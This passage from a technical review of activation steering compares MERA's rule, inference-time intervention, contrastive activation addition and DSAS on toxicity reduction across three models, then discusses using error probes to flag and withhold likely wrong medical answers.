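If errors are a harder target for steering than toxicity, the formula that MERA uses against errors should work better against toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied MERA to toxicity as a comparison for DSAS, their gated steering method. They replaced MERA's error estimator with a probe for toxic text and tried a range of thresholds, without the calibration step that gives MERA its guarantee about accuracy. With a toxicity probe, MERA changes the activations in the same way as LiSeCo, so the experiment also tests LiSeCo's formula independently.

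The table gives the share of toxic continuations on the TET prompts. Each figure is the lowest a method reached while staying within the perplexity and MMLU accuracy limits used in the other DSAS tests.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
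| MERA's rule | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| Inference-time intervention with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Contrastive activation addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

MERA's rule cut toxicity by 48 to 75%, but MERA seldom improved accuracy on MMLU questions. The two experiments used different models and probes, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the idea that steering can reduce toxicity much more easily than it can correct errors.

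The rule beat inference-time intervention on all three models. This is the fairest comparison, since both methods push along a probe's direction. The rule did no better overall than contrastive activation addition, even though it adapts each push. Compared with DSAS, it did best on Gemma, where its trade-off between toxicity and MMLU accuracy was about the same as that of inference-time intervention with DSAS. Its trade-off between toxicity and perplexity was worse on Gemma, and both trade-offs were worse on the Qwen models.

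Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that MERA treats protected text and target text as the same. That probably doesn't explain these results, because both kinds of text were ordinary non-toxic sentences here. The choice of steering direction may matter more. With DSAS, contrastive activation addition did clearly better than inference-time intervention on both Qwen models, which fits the earlier evidence that a difference of means often steers better than a probe's weights.

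### Flagging errors instead of correcting them

An error probe can also be useful without steering. An operator can let the model answer normally, then use the probe to decide which answers to withhold or send to a person. Unlike steering, this can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Basu and colleagues suggest using their hazard probe this way, as an independent monitor.

Liu tested the idea with a probe that estimates whether a finished medical answer is correct. On the 1,273 test questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.610, a small but statistically significant advantage over the best of five simple measures of the model's uncertainty (0.569). Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten answers was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.804.

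When Liu withheld the 40% of answers that the probe trusted least, accuracy on the rest rose from 66.8% to 72.3%. By those figures, about 59% of the withheld answers were correct. Taking the most common of ten answers to each question achieved similar accuracy without withholding any. The probe makes sense when generating ten answers would cost too much and someone can check a large share of the answers.

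Confident errors are hard to flag as well as to correct by steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that their probe flagged hesitant errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident ones. The probe was also no better at distinguishing hesitant errors from confident ones than the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which an operator can measure without training a probe.
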